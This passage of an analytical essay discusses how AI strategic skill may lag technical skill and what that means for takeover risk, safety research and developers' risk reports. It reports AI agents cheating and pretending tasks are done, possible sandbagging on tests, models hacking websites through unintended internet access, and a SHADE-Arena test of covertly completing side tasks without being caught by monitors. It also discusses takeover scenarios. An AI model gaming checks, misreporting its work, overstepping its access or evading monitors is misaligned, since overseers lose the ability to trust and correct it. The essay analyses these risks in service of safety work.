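Suppose strategic skill is L years behind at today's pace. Of those years, W consist of waiting for real-world experience, which extra research can't speed up. If automated research makes everything else s times faster, the gap lasts

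W + (L − W) / s years.

With L = 5 and s = 5, the gap lasts one year if nothing has to wait, three years if half of it does, and five years if all of it does. Greenblatt and Reed disagree mainly about W, which nobody has measured.

People can also change W. Reed points out that businesses and governments own records of real work that AI companies lack, and he thinks they should use the power this gives them. A parliament that kept its private negotiations away from AI would probably lengthen the gap. AI companies could shorten it by entering one industry after another and collecting the experience themselves, which Reed considers plausible.

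In *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026), Michael Dickens warns against assuming that AI will keep improving at what it already does well but won't learn new skills. AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic in 2021, and it has written code autonomously only since 2025. He is especially doubtful of multi-year projects that rely on people for whatever AI is bad at today, because AI may learn to do it before the project ends.

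Dickens doesn't predict which skills AI will gain next, or in what order. His main examples, arithmetic, code and mathematics, are unusually easy to check, so they can't show that AI will learn coalition-building as quickly. But AI's recent gains in forecasting and persuasion support his warning. A government that planned its defences around AI's weakness at politics would need to keep testing whether AI was still weak at it.

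The protection could also end well before Greenblatt's later milestone, because some technical routes to takeover may need much less strategic skill than beating every politician would.

### Clumsy attempts as warnings

A system with great technical skill and poor judgment might try to seize power too early and fail, which would alert people to the danger. One computational physicist who doubts that AI will take over has argued that early AGI would be bad at conquest. All minds and complex programs have flaws, and training removes the ones that hurt a system at its main job but can leave others. Bobby Fischer, for example, played superb chess while believing wild conspiracy theories. An AI trained to run a laboratory could have serious blind spots about armies and governments.

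The physicist also argues that any plan for conquest would include steps the AI couldn't calculate in advance. It would have to experiment, which takes time and might attract attention. An AI that expected a stronger rival to replace it might also rebel early. Each failure would bring more monitoring and more money for safety research.

A reader objected that developers want AI to be good at many of the skills that conquest would require, such as planning, running large organisations and getting people to cooperate. Training AI for those jobs could remove the flaws the physicist is counting on. The objection is good to the extent that developers can train such skills, and so far they have trained them mainly in short episodes.

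Another reader pointed out that if one AI fails to take over, people will build a more capable one. The physicist replied that early failures change what happens next. Suppose the first rogue system has a 1% chance of success, and the chance doubles with each new generation. Over five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 28%. But if every failure leads to defences that cancel out the next system's improvement, each attempt stays at 1% and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%.

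These figures are invented, and the benefit depends on people noticing the failures and responding. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs. It then raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". But Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was not slowing development broadly.

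Even a quick response can make later attempts harder to see. Suppose a model cheats on 100 training tasks and reviewers catch it 80 times. Training then discourages the kinds of cheating they caught but rewards the 20 cases they missed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked why punishment wouldn't just teach the model to be honest, as it usually does with children. Greenblatt answered that it would to some extent, but that the outcome depends on how much cheating goes undetected and is rewarded. He had expected bad behaviour to become rarer but more extreme. That has roughly happened, although a recent rise in its frequency surprised him.

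Clumsy attempts are therefore most useful as warnings if developers find out why they happened.

### Technical help with safety

During the gap, people would also have AI systems that are superb engineers but can't yet outmanoeuvre them. These systems could find security holes, build monitoring tools and check other models' training for mistakes. Greenblatt expects finding bugs to be one of the easier skills to train, because developers can plant a bug and check whether the model finds it. He also hopes people could use AI to oversee other AI.

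But parts of safety research are also hard to verify. Greenblatt says it is much easier to hire someone who can improve a training process than someone who can think carefully about the risks a new training method might create later. A test can detect a gain in a model's speed the same day, but a method that makes models slightly more willing to deceive may show no effect until a much more capable model has something to gain by deceiving.

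AI could therefore speed up safety research and still leave it further behind. If AI does a share c of the work s times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the work as a whole goes

1 / (1 − c + c / s)

times faster. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work of making models more capable but only 50% of the work of making them safe, and does its share 20 times faster. Work on capability would go about 6.9 times faster, and work on safety about 1.9 times. The shares are invented, but the imbalance appears whenever safety work contains more of what AI does badly.

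A developer could reduce the imbalance by spending most of its AI labour on safety, or by waiting for safety work to catch up before training the next model. Either would slow it relative to competitors that didn't do the same.

### Careless AI researchers

Greenblatt's "sloppocalypse" scenario, described on the Dwarkesh Podcast, begins with AI systems that do the easily checked parts of AI research superbly and the moderately checkable parts well enough, so research goes very fast. But they do badly at the subtle parts of making a model safe. They aren't careful, and they don't understand what risks their choices will create.

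Their successors are also careless, somewhat more misaligned, and better at making problems look solved. Staff see signs that something is wrong and sometimes discover that AI has misled them, but competition keeps them from stopping. Greenblatt thinks the process could still recover if the systems became capable and well-intentioned enough in time to start making each generation safer than the last. Otherwise, the models could end up trying hard to get high scores by any means people won't detect.

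In this scenario, the lag in judgment causes the danger. As Patel summarized it, the trouble starts because the AI systems are not very careful or capable researchers. A system with better judgment might have noticed the risk and told someone.

Greenblatt's evidence comes partly from his own work with AI, which he finds more likely than his human colleagues to pretend that it has finished a task. In some of his long research projects, one AI agent cheated despite clear instructions, and other agents built on its result. He says this happens most on tasks at the limit of the systems' ability, where he expects automated safety research to be. Patel replied that a teenager given work beyond his ability would bluff too, so greater ability might solve the problem. Greenblatt thinks a well-intentioned system would admit that it was struggling.

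He doesn't think the bad outcome is inevitable. He said he wouldn't be shocked if AI were well aligned by the time it took over research, with only minor faults, and then made later models even safer. But he doesn't think developers are clearly on track for that.

### Bad advice and false reassurance

Companies would probably also ask AI whether it was safe to continue. Greenblatt worries that a system might write a risk report much like one a person might write, without seriously questioning its own assumptions. If it warned of danger instead, its developers might decide they had trained it on too many stories of disaster, and train it to be more optimistic. Patel said he would be a little sceptical of whatever AI said on the subject, because its opinions might just be the ones training had pushed it to express.

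Political leaders could get bad advice too. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, no model chose to accommodate its opponent, even when it was losing badly. A president who had watched an AI design a new weapon in an afternoon might put too much trust in its advice about whether to use the weapon. If both sides in a crisis consulted copies of the same model, they might get the same bad advice.

Persuasive skill could make this worse. AI already persuades people in text better than elite debaters do, so an AI adviser could become very good at defending plans before it became good at choosing them. A minister with ten minutes to decide would have no time to check its claims.

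Tests of technical skill would not reveal any of this, and they could also miss the gap closing. Reed says that in 2024 and 2025, AI companies' safety frameworks came to treat the automation of AI research as by far the main route to loss of control. If he is right that other skills come from deployment, a model could become a much better negotiator through its work with customers while its research scores hardly changed. A developer that tracked only those scores would miss the improvement.

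Technical tests can also mislead in the other direction. If a system's scores rose sharply while its other skills didn't improve, as Reed predicts, a government that relied on the scores might rush to deploy the system in jobs it couldn't do.

### What Anthropic's risk reports rely on

A developer could argue in its risk reports that poor strategy makes its models safe. Anthropic made a version of this argument in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. It cited "limited reliability on complex tasks" as part of its case that the model couldn't undermine the company's checks on its alignment. Anthropic also argued that the model's limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans would make ambitious harm difficult under monitoring.

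By April, Anthropic was relying on much narrower limits on model ability. In its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, the company wrote that the model "may be capable of performing all the tasks required" for the harms it was considering, assuming plenty of computing power, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. It therefore generally disregarded limits on the model's ability "other than those related to covert activity and reliability".

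Covert activity involves some strategy, because a system has to judge when it can act without being caught. Anthropic had no test for this, so it adapted SHADE-Arena, in which a model must secretly complete a side task while doing its main one. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it completed the side task undetected only about 3.8% of the time. When it was told to be careful and attempt only tasks it was confident of hiding, it attempted just one, and its success rate on that task rose to about 35%. In a second test, the same instruction lowered its success rate.

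Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably recognise good opportunities for covert action, but called the evidence limited because the tests didn't match the situations it was worried about. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the model had done badly on the tests on purpose.

The August report covered newer models and again relied heavily on the claim that they were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". One of the eight dangers it listed was AI that undermines decisions within major governments, which seems to require political skill. But Anthropic's central claim was about whether a model could hide what it was doing, and it didn't depend on the model being bad at politics. In September, Anthropic said it had raised its risk rating because recent incidents had made it less certain, so the higher rating doesn't mean it had measured an improvement in strategic skill.

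Zvi agrees that current models probably lack strong covert abilities, but doubts that Anthropic's tests are good evidence of this. He also objects that Anthropic's model of misalignment excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. A careless AI can do harm without bad aims, for example by training a successor badly. Greenblatt's scenario begins that way, so Anthropic's low rating for misalignment offers little reassurance about that scenario.

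### Making AI a better strategist on purpose

If automated research is dangerous because AI systems have poor judgment, developers could try to improve that judgment. One online proposal is to make AI strategically competent enough to recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous while nobody knows how to do it safely. The systems could then help people arrange a worldwide pause by advising governments and arguing for it in public. Unlike earlier suggestions that AI should simply refuse to work on more capable AI, this proposal would have people and AI act together.

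Its author had hoped to make AI better at philosophy so it could help people through the whole transition to advanced AI. He now thinks strategy may be easier to train. Both provide little real-world feedback and depend on human judges, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and a model can start with simpler strategic problems and work up to harder ones.

In a podcast interview, Greenblatt describes a scenario where such skill might be useful. He imagines well-intentioned AI researchers telling their company that they can't make the next generation safe in the time available. They would then need governments to slow development, and a brilliant engineer with no political sense might not know how to persuade them.

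A commenter doubted that a lack of strategic insight is the main obstacle, because plenty of people already see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't get the world to coordinate. The commenter added that AI systems will at some point have much more influence than these people. That helps only if the systems use their influence as people would want, and an AI with enough influence to stop the world's AI companies might also have enough to take control from everyone else.

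The proposal's author similarly warns that better strategy could help the near-human systems take over if they are misaligned. Developers would therefore have to establish that a model was well aligned before training it to be a better strategist. Anthropic's evidence of alignment depends partly on its models being bad at keeping secrets and choosing when to act, and training in strategy could make them better at both. Another commenter expects AI's strategic skill to improve whether or not anyone adopts the proposal, in which case that evidence would become less reliable anyway.
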